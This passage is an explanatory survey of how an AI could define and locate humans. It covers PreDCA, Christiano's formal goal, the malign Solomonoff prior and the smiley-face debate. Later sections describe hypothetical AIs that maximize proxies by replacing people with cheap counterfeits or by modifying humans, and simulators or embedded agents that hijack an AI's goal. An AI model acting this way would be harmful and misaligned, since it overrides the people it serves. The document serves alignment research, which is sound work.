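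The principle also admits fertilized eggs, which Noonan intended but others consider an objection to it. It would also admit a kitten that Tooley imagined, injected with a chemical that would make it grow up with the mind of a human adult. He expected readers to agree that killing the kitten would not be wrong. Warren imagined alien scientists capturing her space traveller. They could grow each of his cells into a complete person with his memories and skills, so his death would produce hundreds of thousands of people. She maintained that he may escape, even if they wanted to hold him for only a day.

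Noonan dismissed Tooley's kitten objection as a fantasy. It is harder to dismiss when a very capable AI uses the definition, because what something could become depends on what technology can do with it. If a system can grow a person from any cell, a definition based on potential would count every living human body as trillions of potential humans. Restricting the rule to what a being would become "naturally" avoids this, but it requires deciding what counts as natural development for a premature baby in an incubator.

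Another reply is that a newborn or a coma patient is human because she belongs to a kind whose typical members have these capacities. Noonan's version was that anyone conceived by human parents is human. Lusthaus (1985), writing against intelligence thresholds, quotes a similar formula by Robertson, which makes human parentage necessary and sufficient for being human, "whatever the characteristics of the offspring". All four humans in the table pass the parentage test and the chimpanzee fails.

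This gives the classification most people expect, but ancestry or genes now determine who belongs to the kind, and the capacities only explain why the kind matters. An emulation therefore fails even though it has the capacities. Dennett thought a person's dignity does not depend on having been born of a woman, or on having been born at all. He compared taking offence at the mere possibility of not being biologically human to a sort of racism.

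A genetic definition also makes it hard to say when a human stops existing. Santa Clara University's *Ethics and Personhood* considers the view that a person is fully present at conception, when there is only an undifferentiated embryo with human DNA. If that is enough, it's hard to see how anyone could be declared dead before their last cell had decomposed. Brody's criterion avoids this problem by using brain activity to mark both when a person begins to exist and when they die. As Macklin reports it, a fetus becomes a person at about six weeks, and a person dies when brain activity ends. Newborns, people with dementia and many coma patients would count as persons under this criterion, but so would a chimpanzee unless the rule requires a human brain.

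Macklin concluded that writers choose a standard to suit moral views they already hold, and that "person" therefore can't help settle disputes about those views. Brody feared that if being human is a matter of decision, a prejudiced majority can decide that a minority does not qualify. Hauerwas preferred to ask what is human only about ourselves, by asking how we must behave to remain humane. An AI that has to protect or obey humans can't follow this advice, because it must classify others to act at all.

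### Finding agents in a world model

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a protocol called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. It replaces vague criteria such as "self-control" with mathematical definitions. An AI would use them to find the people who brought it into existence, infer what they want and act on that. Kosoy has only outlined the protocol, and several of its parts still lack a full definition.

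PreDCA belongs to a framework called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an AI considers hypotheses about the whole universe, including itself, from the outside. Each hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of all possible programs. A program's output is a matter of mathematics, but the AI can be uncertain about mathematics too, and it can consider what the world would look like if a program gave a different output.

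The AI finds out which programs are running by checking whether the world would be different if a program's output were different. Suppose a robot turns left if a certain program outputs 0 and right if it outputs 1. Changing the output would change what the robot does, so the program is running somewhere in the world. If changing the output would change nothing, the program isn't running. A human brain also computes, so a person appears in the AI's model as a running program, which the AI can find without recognizing neurons.

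The AI must then pick out the agents among these programs. Kosoy measures a program's intelligence by how rarely a random policy would do as well in its place. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. Let G be the program, G* the policy it actually follows, and U a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. The score is

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G*)]

where π is a policy drawn at random. If half of all random policies do at least as well as G, the score is 1 bit. If one policy in 2²⁰ does as well, which is about one in a million, the score is 20 bits.

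The score depends on the goal U, and the AI does not know G's goal in advance. It could invent a goal that G achieves perfectly, namely doing exactly what G does, and by that standard even a table would score perfectly. Kosoy therefore subtracts K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the goal. Suppose a shopper picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket of fruit and vegetables. "Pick red things" is a shorter description than the list of four items, so the AI prefers it as an account of what she wants. The difference g(G | U) − K(U) measures how much the program looks like an agent with that goal.

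Whether the subtraction works depends on how one draws the random policies. Suppose a 1,000-bit program makes 5,000 yes-or-no choices. If random policies flip a coin for each choice, only one in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ behaves exactly like the program. The empty goal "behave exactly like this program" then scores 5,000 bits, and subtracting the length of its description removes only about 1,000, so it still scores higher than many sensible goals. The problem disappears if the draw favours policies with short programs. A policy that takes 1,000 bits to write then has a chance of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the empty goal scores at most about 1,000 bits, and the subtraction leaves it with roughly nothing. A sensible goal with a short description can still score higher.

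The measure doesn't rely on IQ tests and applies to any program, but using it alone to define "human" would repeat Fletcher's mistake. A newborn would score low on almost any goal, while a chess engine scores highly at winning chess. Raising the pass mark would exclude infants long before it excluded capable machines. Kosoy uses the score to find agents and infer their goals, and treats it as only one clue to which agents are human.

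### From precursors to the user

PreDCA selects agents mostly by their role in the AI's history. An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have acted in a way that prevented the AI from existing. The engineer who started the program is a precursor, because she could have left it switched off. Her cat may be another, since it could have chewed through the power cable. Distant aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago also qualify.

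The definition's calculation gives no usable answer if a hypothesis already includes the engineer building the AI, because supposing that she doesn't build it contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests looking at less specific versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's behaviour open. She lists possible gaps in the definition of a precursor among her main concerns.

The condition does block decoys that the AI builds itself, such as a program that passes as the user and is easy to please. Such a program would exist only because of what the AI did, so it couldn't have prevented the AI's existence and is not a precursor. Kosoy also has the AI infer people's goals from the time before it existed, so it gains nothing by manipulating them afterwards. But children born after the AI is created are not precursors either, so they too would depend on the goodwill of others.

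Next the AI has to decide which precursors are human. Kosoy proposed a rough classifier to sort them into benign, irrelevant and malign. It should classify humans as benign, and animals and earlier AIs as irrelevant. The classifier could use the intelligence score, the computing resources each agent needs, a rough model of humans from neuroscience, and whatever people know about other AIs. This step most resembles an ordinary test for being human, and it is the least developed. Kosoy said she had no concrete plan for it and that it would require knowledge from outside computer science. Once the AI has identified the humans, it combines their utility functions and acts on the result.

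In a refinement, Kosoy narrowed the choice from all humans in the AI's past to the person using it. She identifies the user by how quickly information can travel from the AI to that person and back, which she describes with two cones. One spreads forward from the moment the AI starts and contains everything its actions can affect. The other reaches back from a later time t and contains everything that can affect the AI by then. An agent in both cones can receive information from the AI and influence it before t. Someone at the keyboard may do this within seconds, whereas an agent four light years away needs at least eight years. As a first approximation, the user is the precursor who falls inside both cones at the smallest t.

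The AI measures the influence by working out how much one agent's observations would reveal about the other's action if that action were random. If the AI displays a random bit and the user reads it, she receives one bit of information about its action. The influence is weaker in the other direction because the AI's sensors can't register every nerve signal in her brain. Kosoy therefore considered setting t at a value that only the user should meet and selecting the agent with the strongest connection.

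| Step | What decides it | Type of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Finding running programs | Whether the world would differ if the output differed | Functional |
| Scoring agents and inferring goals | How well a policy serves a simple goal | Functional |
| Finding precursors | Whether the agent could have prevented the AI | Causal history |
| Classifying humans | Intelligence, computing resources and a rough model of the brain | Mostly functional |
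| Finding the user | How quickly and strongly the agent and the AI affect each other | Causal connection |

Nothing in the last step is specifically human. A monitoring program on the same computer could read the AI's output and respond long before a person had read the first word. If that program existed earlier and could have blocked the AI's launch, it would be a precursor too, and a closer one. Either the classifier or a minimum score for being an agent must still exclude it.

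Because its steps are functional, PreDCA also does not distinguish between a person and an equivalent program. In Kosoy's framework, a program functionally equivalent to an uploaded human counts as an uploaded human. Martín Soto, who has written an exposition and a critique of the protocol, thought that it might therefore identify people where there are none. He argued that the method actually detects which outputs the world contains information about, and that the outputs of different programs can be logically linked.

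In his example, one program searches for proof that a mathematical theory is consistent. Another simulates a person who receives an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction in the theory, and it reports whether the person screamed. Each program's answer determines the other's. The question is whether the simulated person exists when only the search is running. Kosoy replied that a real or simulated person produces many outputs besides the scream, and the AI would find those running too. If the world contains only the one-bit answer, there is no person. By this standard, a counterfeit would have to reproduce far more than a single response, but something that reproduced all the relevant computations would pass, whatever it was made of.

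### The dispute over simulators

PreDCA has to deal with false hypotheses as well as real objects. An AI that prefers simple explanations might come to believe that it lives in a simulation, because a simple universe with a simulator in it may take fewer bits to describe than the complicated world we see. It would then see the simulator as a precursor, since the simulator could have chosen not to run the simulation. The AI might take the simulator for its user and serve it, even if no simulator exists. Kosoy's original protocol discards any hypothesis that contains a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.

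Soto worried mainly that this moves the hardest part of the problem into the classifier. The AI must search an enormous range of hypotheses for the true one, and that range includes simulators that resemble humans closely enough to pass the test. A rough model of human thinking would not exclude them. A requirement about human bodies might, but the AI would then have to locate bodies in its world model, and new counterfeits could satisfy that requirement too.

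Kosoy answered that she no longer thought a model of human cognition was necessary. When she introduced the causal cones, she had still warned that a malign hypothesis might be constructed so that the simulator counts as the user. She later conjectured that if an AI and a user can each see what the other sees and start with compatible assumptions, they must end up with compatible beliefs. If so, the user should also believe any simulation hypothesis that convinced the AI, and in that hypothesis the user would still be the user. The conjecture has not been proved, and it might hold only if the AI and the user already have similar goals, which could make the argument circular.

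Soto then objected to the cones themselves. A simulator could influence the AI by making tiny changes to the simulated world that depend on the simulator's own behaviour. It could also slow the simulation down and read the AI's outputs before the simulated user does. The simulator would then have a tighter connection to the AI than the user has, so the AI would select the simulator.

In reply, Kosoy described a revised rule. Every agent whose connection is closer than a fixed threshold counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that has no user or more than one. If a simulator falls inside the threshold along with the real user, the AI discards the hypothesis that contains that simulator. But if an earlier AI system in the real world also fell inside the threshold and qualified as a precursor, the AI would have to discard the true hypothesis for having two users.

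Soto pointed out that the simulator might bring itself inside the threshold and push the user out. Kosoy replied that it couldn't, because a believable simulation must match everything the AI observes, including how it and the user respond to each other. The connection between them must therefore be as quick as in reality. Soto thought this was strictly true only if the AI knew every detail of its surroundings. Where the AI was uncertain, for instance about parts of the user's brain, a simulator could introduce small delays. Kosoy answered that a small delay would leave the user inside the threshold, and Soto accepted this.

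Kosoy considered another case more worrying. Instead of simulating the user in full, a simulator could run a coarse imitation that gives the right responses but is too crude to register as an agent, leaving the simulator as the only user. Kosoy suggested that the protocol might need a definition of a "coarse-grained agent" so that the imitation could count as the user. Alternatively, anything good enough to imitate an agent at this level might itself be an agent with nearly the same goals, in which case the protocol would need no change. She left the question to further mathematical work.

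Soto had also doubted that any procedure people could design would filter out so many kinds of attack. Kosoy compared the task to cryptography, where protocols can withstand every attack within their assumptions even though there are vastly many possible attacks. She hopes to turn her informal arguments into a similar guarantee. Such a guarantee matters because PreDCA gives people little chance to correct a mistake. Once the AI is confident that it has found its user, it defers to people only as far as the goals it has inferred require.

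## Defining one person as the simplest program that reproduces recorded behaviour

PreDCA has to find its user among all the agents in a world model. Designers could avoid that search by starting with one volunteer they already know is human. They would record her inputs, such as questions on a screen, and her responses. They would then define her as the simplest program that gives the same responses to the same inputs.

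*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) uses such a definition to write down a complete goal for an AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that determines what is valuable, instead of a list of valuable things. Here the procedure places the program that stands for the volunteer in an imaginary environment with immense computing power, lets her think for as long as she likes, and gives the AI whatever goal she settles on. Nobody has to run the procedure, because the AI only needs to reason about how it would end. Christiano presented this as, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

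This definition counts the shortest program that reproduces the volunteer's whole record as the volunteer. A program that misses any part of the record fails, so there is no pass mark to adjust. A counterfeit is a program that reproduces the record but would act differently from her in some other situation. The definition doesn't classify newborns or coma patients, so what happens to them depends on what the volunteer wants.

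### Program length as a measure of simplicity

The recording alone can't define a person, because many programs reproduce it. One stores every recorded response and answers "banana" to everything else. If the recording is long, a preference for short programs excludes this one, because a program that captures the habits behind the responses doesn't need to store each response.

The record consists of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and responses y₁, …, yₙ. A program fits the record if, for every i, it returns yᵢ after receiving inputs x₁ through xᵢ. The definition selects the shortest program that fits, measured in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

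A less strict version keeps every program that fits the record and gives each a weight of 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin for every bit. To predict the volunteer's next response, this version adds up the weights of the programs that give each possible response and compares the totals. The weighting over all possible programs is called the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior. It is precisely defined, although no computer can calculate it exactly. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes them by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two, but that amount can be large enough to change which program is shortest.

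Suppose the record shows a woman agreeing to 40 loan requests, each for less than £20. One program accepts every request, and another accepts only requests below £50. Both fit the whole record. Suppose also that the first program is 30 bits long and the second is 45, because the second has to store a number and a comparison. If the next request is for £10,000, the first program accepts it and the second rejects it. The definition selects the first program, and the softer version gives it 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as much weight as the second.

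The second program may well be the better description of her. It is longer because it contains a rule that no recorded request tested. More recording would help, because if she once refuses a request for £200, the first program no longer fits. But her limit could still lie anywhere between £20 and £200, and the simplest program will tend to use whichever number in that range takes the fewest bits to write.

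Human minds are fragile: a small injury or a dose of a drug can change someone's behaviour drastically, so a slightly wrong program might amount to a different person. This fragility also makes errors easier to detect, because a slightly wrong program soon mispredicts the recorded behaviour. The remaining errors appear only in situations outside the record. Christiano's proposal relies on such a situation, because no volunteer has ever lived with immense computing power and unlimited time to think.

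### A whole universe as the shortest description

A program that describes the volunteer directly must contain a great deal about her brain, including her memories and habits. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the simplest specification of her behaviour may instead consist mostly of that description. Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) lists this as one of several ways a simplicity-based definition can go wrong.

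*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) compares four programs that would predict what a particular person types. The first simulates her and her immediate surroundings, the second the entire Earth, and the third the whole universe from the beginning of time. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours. Simulating the whole universe takes far more computation than simulating one person, but only the length of the program counts. The universe probably had a simpler beginning than the Earth, so the program for the universe may be shorter, even after adding the instructions for finding the right person and reading what she types, which Xu expects to be complicated.

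The resulting predictions may be perfectly accurate, but they don't describe the volunteer separately from her world, and they are useless for questions about situations that never arise. The designers want to know what she would do in the imaginary environment, which she never enters in the simulated history. A program that simulates this history can ignore its inputs and still fit the record, because it prints what she actually typed. If the designers then give it a new question, it prints whatever she happened to type next.

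If physics involves chance, the program would also have to store the outcomes of the chance events that affected her responses, which could make it longer than a direct description. The designers could instead count running time as well as length. This would penalize programs that simulate a universe, but it would also penalize detailed models of a brain and favour fast, shallow imitations. Christiano thought that changing the complexity measure might solve individual hazards, but that no general solution was readily available.

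### Interference with the record

The other hazards Christiano listed involve agents who influence the result. Someone with far more computing power might be simulating the volunteer and the experiment meant to define her. This simulator could find out what she will say before she says it and, if it can also alter her surroundings, control the experiment's outcome without her noticing. PreDCA has a similar difficulty with simulators, but there the danger is that the AI will mistake the simulator for its user. Here the volunteer remains the person being defined, but the simulator can change what she appears to do.

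The person or agent being defined may also influence the experiment. An agent might work out that others are trying to understand its behaviour and shape its output accordingly. Christiano had in mind agents that use timeless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if its choice also determined the output of every accurate model of itself. Even without such a theory, a human volunteer who knows that the recording will determine an AI's goal may give more generous answers than she would in ordinary life. The definition would then describe how she behaves when she knows she is being recorded.

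### Capture by agents inside the programs

In 2016 Christiano developed these worries into a general argument that the Solomonoff prior may be "malign", meaning that agents inside some of its programs could steer its predictions. Xu explains the argument with an imaginary programming language in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to use a single command that runs quoted text as ordinary code, but the language's safety features don't apply to code run this way. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts the volunteer might run another universe in which someone simulates ours.

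Such a universe might need very little code. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. He estimates that the rules, a starting pattern that gives rise to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading one cell could take about 16 bytes. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, for which he suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He thinks it would take at least a million bytes to single out an important decision that someone makes using the prior. The code for a universe with intelligent agents could therefore be a small part of any program long enough to predict the inputs to that decision.

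The agents might discover that the physics of their universe is simple, and realize that events there influence predictions made elsewhere with the Solomonoff prior. If they care about other universes, they have a reason to look for places where someone uses the prior to make an important decision. They could simulate such a place, work out what its inhabitants have observed, and reproduce those observations wherever a short program would likely read them.

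They would reproduce the volunteer's recorded responses exactly, because a single error would disqualify their program. After the record ends, they could change the output. If an AI takes its goal from the selected program, they could then choose that goal.

Their program has to compete with one that simulates our universe and reads the volunteer's keyboard. That program needs extra code to specify which person, keyboard and moment to read. The agents look for important decisions themselves, so their program can leave out some of this information. Xu guesses that they would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and perhaps one decision in a thousand. Concentrating on these would multiply their influence by between 10⁹ and 10¹², which is equivalent to shortening their program by about 30 to 40 bits.

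In the loan example, an additional rule made the program 15 bits longer. Xu argues that a program can behave well and later change without containing a rule for the change. Its code contains only the physics and starting conditions of the agents' universe. The agents form the plan to match the record and then depart from it when they think about their situation, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length.

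### Objections to the capture argument

Agents in different universes would want different things, so their influences might cancel out. Xu replies that weight falls so quickly as programs get longer that, for any particular decision, the influence of agents in the simplest universe where anyone cares about it may outweigh the rest. The agents would also have to give up computing power they could use in their own universe. He accepts that this might deter some, but a civilization with abundant computing power and many universes to influence might consider it worthwhile.

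The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, doubts that the agents could know enough to carry out the plan. They live inside a program, so they can't calculate the exact Solomonoff prior or simulate anyone who uses it. Although they could influence that prior, they couldn't work out which influence they want. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they would have little influence on it, because a practical method would favour programs that answer quickly and give little weight to one that runs an entire universe before its first prediction.

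A commenter responded that influencing a procedure often requires much less knowledge than carrying it out. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist was not persuaded that approximate reasoning would work here, because the prior contains the agents trying to predict it, and in a self-referential system like this a tiny error can change the whole result.

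The objection is weaker against a definition of a person than against a working predictor. The designers would write the definition down but never compute it, so a program could still simulate their world, including the recording session. The agents would still have to anticipate how the AI will reason about a definition that it can't compute either.

Wyeth (2025) used to reject the argument but takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Prediction with the Solomonoff prior treats observations as a sequence of bits that could come from anywhere, including the inside of a star, and does not assume that a predictor must be running on some machine in the world. A non-malign program therefore needs bits to specify that the observations reach a thinking being. A universe full of agents interested only in decision makers already supplies much of that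 information.

Wyeth nevertheless guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, because many conditions would have to hold for it to be. The agents' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have enough computing power to simulate them, and perhaps coordinate with rivals attempting the same thing. He also expects the danger to decrease with time, because each important moment that passes without interference is evidence that no one is waiting to interfere, although this evidence accumulates slowly.

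A definition based on a finished recording lacks that continuing evidence. After the session, nobody compares the selected program with the volunteer, and the AI relies on the program for situations she will never be in.

Limiting the search might help. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested considering only programs up to a fixed length that finish within a fixed time. The total prediction error would then exceed that of any program in this set by no more than roughly that program's length in bits. Another commenter pointed out that a limit on the total does not determine when the errors occur. A program with goals of its own could predict accurately for years and then make a single false prediction when it mattered.

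The argument remains a conjecture about an idealized method, and its estimates are mostly guesses. A designer using the method to set an AI's goal permanently would need a proof that capture can't happen, and none of the replies contains one.

### Imitating a particular person

Nobody can search all programs for the shortest one that reproduces a person's recorded behaviour, but language models that draw on someone's messages or survey answers roughly indicate how much such a record reveals. These models already contain detailed information about people in general, so the record only has to supply what distinguishes this person from others.

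Wellyanto and colleagues tested this with the Personal Imitation Game. The interrogator knows who the target is and chats with two hidden players, the target and an impersonator, to work out which is which. In the version with three human players, all three know one another. They spend up to ten minutes in a chat room discussing a set topic, such as how to save a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. A correct guess earns the interrogator and target $5 each, and a wrong one earns the impersonator $10. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the topic, because asking what the target gave the interrogator for their birthday, for example, would identify the target at once.

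Ten groups of three people played this version. Afterwards they described the clues they had used, including writing style, personality and facts about the target's life. Wellyanto and colleagues then built a system to imitate one member of their team. It combined a language model, instructions based on those clues, and a search through ten years of the team member's personal messages. Twenty friends and colleagues took part in the test.

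In ten rounds, the system took the team member's place and a friend acted as the impersonator. Interrogators chose the system as the real person in seven. In another 20 rounds, the system competed against the real team member, and interrogators chose the team member in 13.

Neither result differs reliably from guessing. If every interrogator had tossed a coin, results at least this uneven would occur 34 per cent of the time in the ten rounds and 26 per cent in the twenty. The 13 correct choices are compatible with a true success rate from about 43 to 82 per cent, so friends may be unable to tell the system from the person, or may recognize the person four times out of five.

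Wellyanto and colleagues describe two related projects that give some idea of what such systems get right. IMPersona gives a model access to someone's message history, then has people who know that person chat with a single partner and judge whether it is human. Training the model further on the messages (fine-tuning) worked better than giving it instructions. The Individual Turing Test uses about ten years of a volunteer's private messages and asks acquaintances to rank possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Current methods failed with acquaintances but did much better with strangers. Fine-tuning captured the volunteer's everyday style better, while methods that look up old messages were better at capturing personal preferences and opinions.

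An AI that takes its goal from a model of someone needs that model to get the person's preferences and opinions right, and the evidence on whether models can do this is discouraging. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies by Peng and colleagues on "digital twins", language models given more than 500 of a person's survey answers. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses had a correlation of only 0.20 with those of the people they represented, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins did only modestly better than a model given no information about the individual. Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to "insufficient individuation", meaning that a model can describe a population well and still miss the particular person.

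These systems don't reproduce their records exactly, which the definition requires, so their failures don't refute it. But any method, even a better model, could fail in the same way when its only record is casual messages, because they contain few occasions on which someone's deeper commitments made a difference.

### What behaviour leaves open about values

Even a program that matched the volunteer in every possible situation would not settle what she values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) assumes an AI that already knows everything a person would do. The AI tries to separate her behaviour into a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. The two parts fit her policy π whenever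 p(R) = π.

For any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. The table applies the result to a woman who smokes every day and tries to quit every January.

| What she values | How she plans | What this implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Health, and some pleasure from smoking | With ordinary human weaknesses | She wants to quit but often gives in to temptation |
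| The exact opposite | By reversing her values, then planning as above | She wants to ruin her health and systematically acts against her own wishes |
| Doing exactly what she does | By always taking the most rewarding action | She never makes a mistake |
| Avoiding exactly what she does | By always taking the least rewarding action | She always makes the worst choice |
| Nothing | By following a fixed routine | She has no preferences to satisfy |

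All five descriptions predict the same behaviour, including everything she would say about herself. An AI that acts on the wrong one could do great harm. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that applies to an AI with no information about which reward function is correct. Whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

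Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Any description that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the woman's behaviour. The last three contain almost nothing else, so they are among the shortest possible. The first must also separate her wishes from her weaknesses, which Mindermann and Armstrong argue makes it longer. The second is only a couple of minus signs longer than the first, so the Solomonoff weighting gives nearly equal weight to a woman who values her health and one who wants to destroy it. One could invent a programming language in which the correct description is the shortest, but only by already knowing which description is correct.

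People do make such judgements about one another, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", assumptions about values or planning that observation alone cannot supply. An AI would need some of these assumptions too, though they may be fairly short. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a rule that searches an agent's code for one component that assigns values and another that consults it to choose actions. The rule can be much simpler than the agent and still recover its values. It works on many programs written in this form, but a human brain is unlikely to be divided so clearly.

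PreDCA already includes this kind of assumption. Its score favours goals that a program achieves unusually well, which excludes the woman who always makes the worst choice. But it may also make a regular human weakness look like something the person wants.

Under the goal that Christiano formalized, the AI relies on what the modelled volunteer would decide after long reflection, so it doesn't have to separate her values from her mistakes. She can decide for herself that her smoking was a mistake. Treating her final decision as correct is also a normative assumption. If a thousand years of thought led her to defend a prejudice more skilfully instead of giving it up, the AI would adopt the prejudice.

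## What happens when an optimizer maximizes the test score

A definition of "human" may work well for classifying existing things and still fail when an AI's goal is to produce whatever satisfies the definition. Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued for years about a failure of this kind.

### The smiling-faces exchange

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed that a simple system learn to recognize happiness from faces and voices, and that a superintelligent machine use the result as its fixed values. This is the proposal Soares later criticized. Hibbard preferred it to laws of robotics because he worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in the laws. He also warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number. A machine maximizing average happiness, for example, might cause the deaths of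 unhappy people.

In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that a euphoric drug or "quintillions" of tiny mannequins could satisfy the goal, and that the AI would seem to work well until it could replace people with the mannequins. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent mind would build a model of what makes people happy in the long run, such as family, freedom and friends, and act on it. He compared such a mind to a baby whose simple liking for warmth and milk grows into a rich set of values about its mother. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had no wish to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

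Yudkowsky repeated the objection in a 2006 draft book chapter, in which the AI fills the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called this contradictory because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. He added in an email, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its recognizer would read faces better than people do.

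In his reply of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a human smile. But telling things apart is easier than sorting them into the classes someone has in mind. Suppose the training examples are human smiles labelled "plus" and dogs, cats, boats and cars labelled "minus". One rule that fits them accepts only human smiles, and another also accepts smileys. The examples contain no smileys, so they can't determine which rule the system learns. A more intelligent system would notice more differences between a smiley and a face, but it couldn't learn from those differences which rule its programmers wanted.

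Hibbard assumed that the AI's understanding of happiness would correct its goal. In an earlier email (6 June 2006), Yudkowsky objected that the AI is its code, so it doesn't inspect the code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing. During development the AI can't make microscopic smileys, so nobody tells it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, the smileys far outnumber the programmers' frowns. Hibbard's wife is a poor analogy for the same reason. He cared about her as well as the sound of her voice, while an AI built to value the sound might not care about her at all.

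By 2004, Hibbard had replaced his fixed recognizer with a design in which the AI keeps learning who is human and who is happy. The people it currently recognizes as human reinforce this learning by agreeing with it. Yudkowsky answered that tiny loudspeakers could also supply the agreement. In *Magical Categories* (2008), he imagined the AI making copies of things it classes as programmers, all saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

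This is a serious problem for a definition of "human", because in this design those who count as human also correct the definition. Real people could reject a few counterfeits that the AI had admitted by mistake, but if counterfeits ever outnumbered real people, the counterfeits would decide who else counts.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard admitted a mistake, but not the one Yudkowsky had described in 2006. He now thought the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, and also moot now that he had given up the proposal. *Magical Categories* had made a similar point, that even an AI with a perfect concept of a human smile might fix people's faces in permanent smiles and start copying them. A correct definition of "human" would therefore prevent only some of these failures.

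### Edge instantiation

The smileys in Yudkowsky's example are microscopic because an AI that maximizes the number of smiles with a limited amount of matter does best by making each one as small as possible. Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* that such extremes are typical. Maximizing tends to produce strange results systematically, not just by bad luck as a vague instruction might.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a general version of the argument in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes an objective that depends on only k of the n variables describing the world, it will often set the other variables to extreme values, including any that people care about.

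*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models an AI whose objective rises with only some of the attributes of the world that people value. All the attributes compete for resources. The paper proves that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum, because otherwise the AI could increase its score by moving resources from an omitted attribute to one that counts. Because the result depends on this competition, leaving eye colour out of a test wouldn't lead an AI to favour any particular colour if all colours took the same resources, but leaving out memory, feeling or lifespan would give it a reason to provide less of them if they took resources to provide.

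Designers may miss such a solution because they compare only the options they can think of. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a 2009 talk in which Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, suggested rewarding an AI for finding better ways to compress what it observes. He expected this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would earn more reward by building a device that encrypts a long string of identical digits and then reveals the key. The encrypted string looks random until the key arrives, and then it compresses to almost nothing. Schmidhuber may have been right that science scored highest among the options he had considered, but the AI would search a larger set.

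### Humans and counterfeits on a budget

Suppose an AI defines "human" as anything that passes a chat test, and it has 1,000,000 units of resources to maximize the number of things that pass. Creating and supporting a human uses 100 units, while a program that passes the test uses 0.01. The AI can have 10,000 humans or 100,000,000 programs, so it chooses the programs.

The designers then require a body. This raises the minimum resources needed to make a counterfeit to 10 units, a thousand times the previous minimum, but the AI can still make 100,000 of them.

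| What the AI makes | Cost of each | Number it can afford |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 10,000 |
| Programs that pass the chat test | 0.01 | 100,000,000 |
| Counterfeits with the required body | 10 | 100,000 |
| Counterfeits that cost slightly less than a human | 99 | 10,101 |
| Counterfeits that cost slightly more than a human | 101 | 9,900 |

In general, suppose the AI has B units of resources and makes nᵢ things of each type i that passes the test, using cᵢ units for each thing. It maximizes the sum of the nᵢ while keeping the sum of cᵢnᵢ no greater than B. The largest possible total is B divided by the lowest cᵢ, which the AI reaches by making only the type that needs the fewest units. It therefore makes humans only if nothing else that passes needs fewer units than a human. If something else needs exactly as many, the AI has no reason to prefer either.

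A counterfeit that needs 99 units of resources displaces humans as completely as one that needs 0.01. People who already exist aren't safe either if the AI is allowed to use the resources that support them. In the first version of the example, the resources for one human could run 10,000 programs. Requiring the AI to support everyone now alive first would protect them, provided the AI could identify them without the chat test, but all remaining resources would still go to counterfeits.

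The problem remains with a graded score. If the AI maximizes the sum of everyone's scores, it chooses the type with the highest score per unit of resources. If a human scores 1 and requires 100 units, that is 0.01 points per unit. A program that scores only 0.1 but requires 0.01 units yields 10 points per unit, a thousand times as much. The AI can therefore choose a crude imitation even when every human scores far higher.

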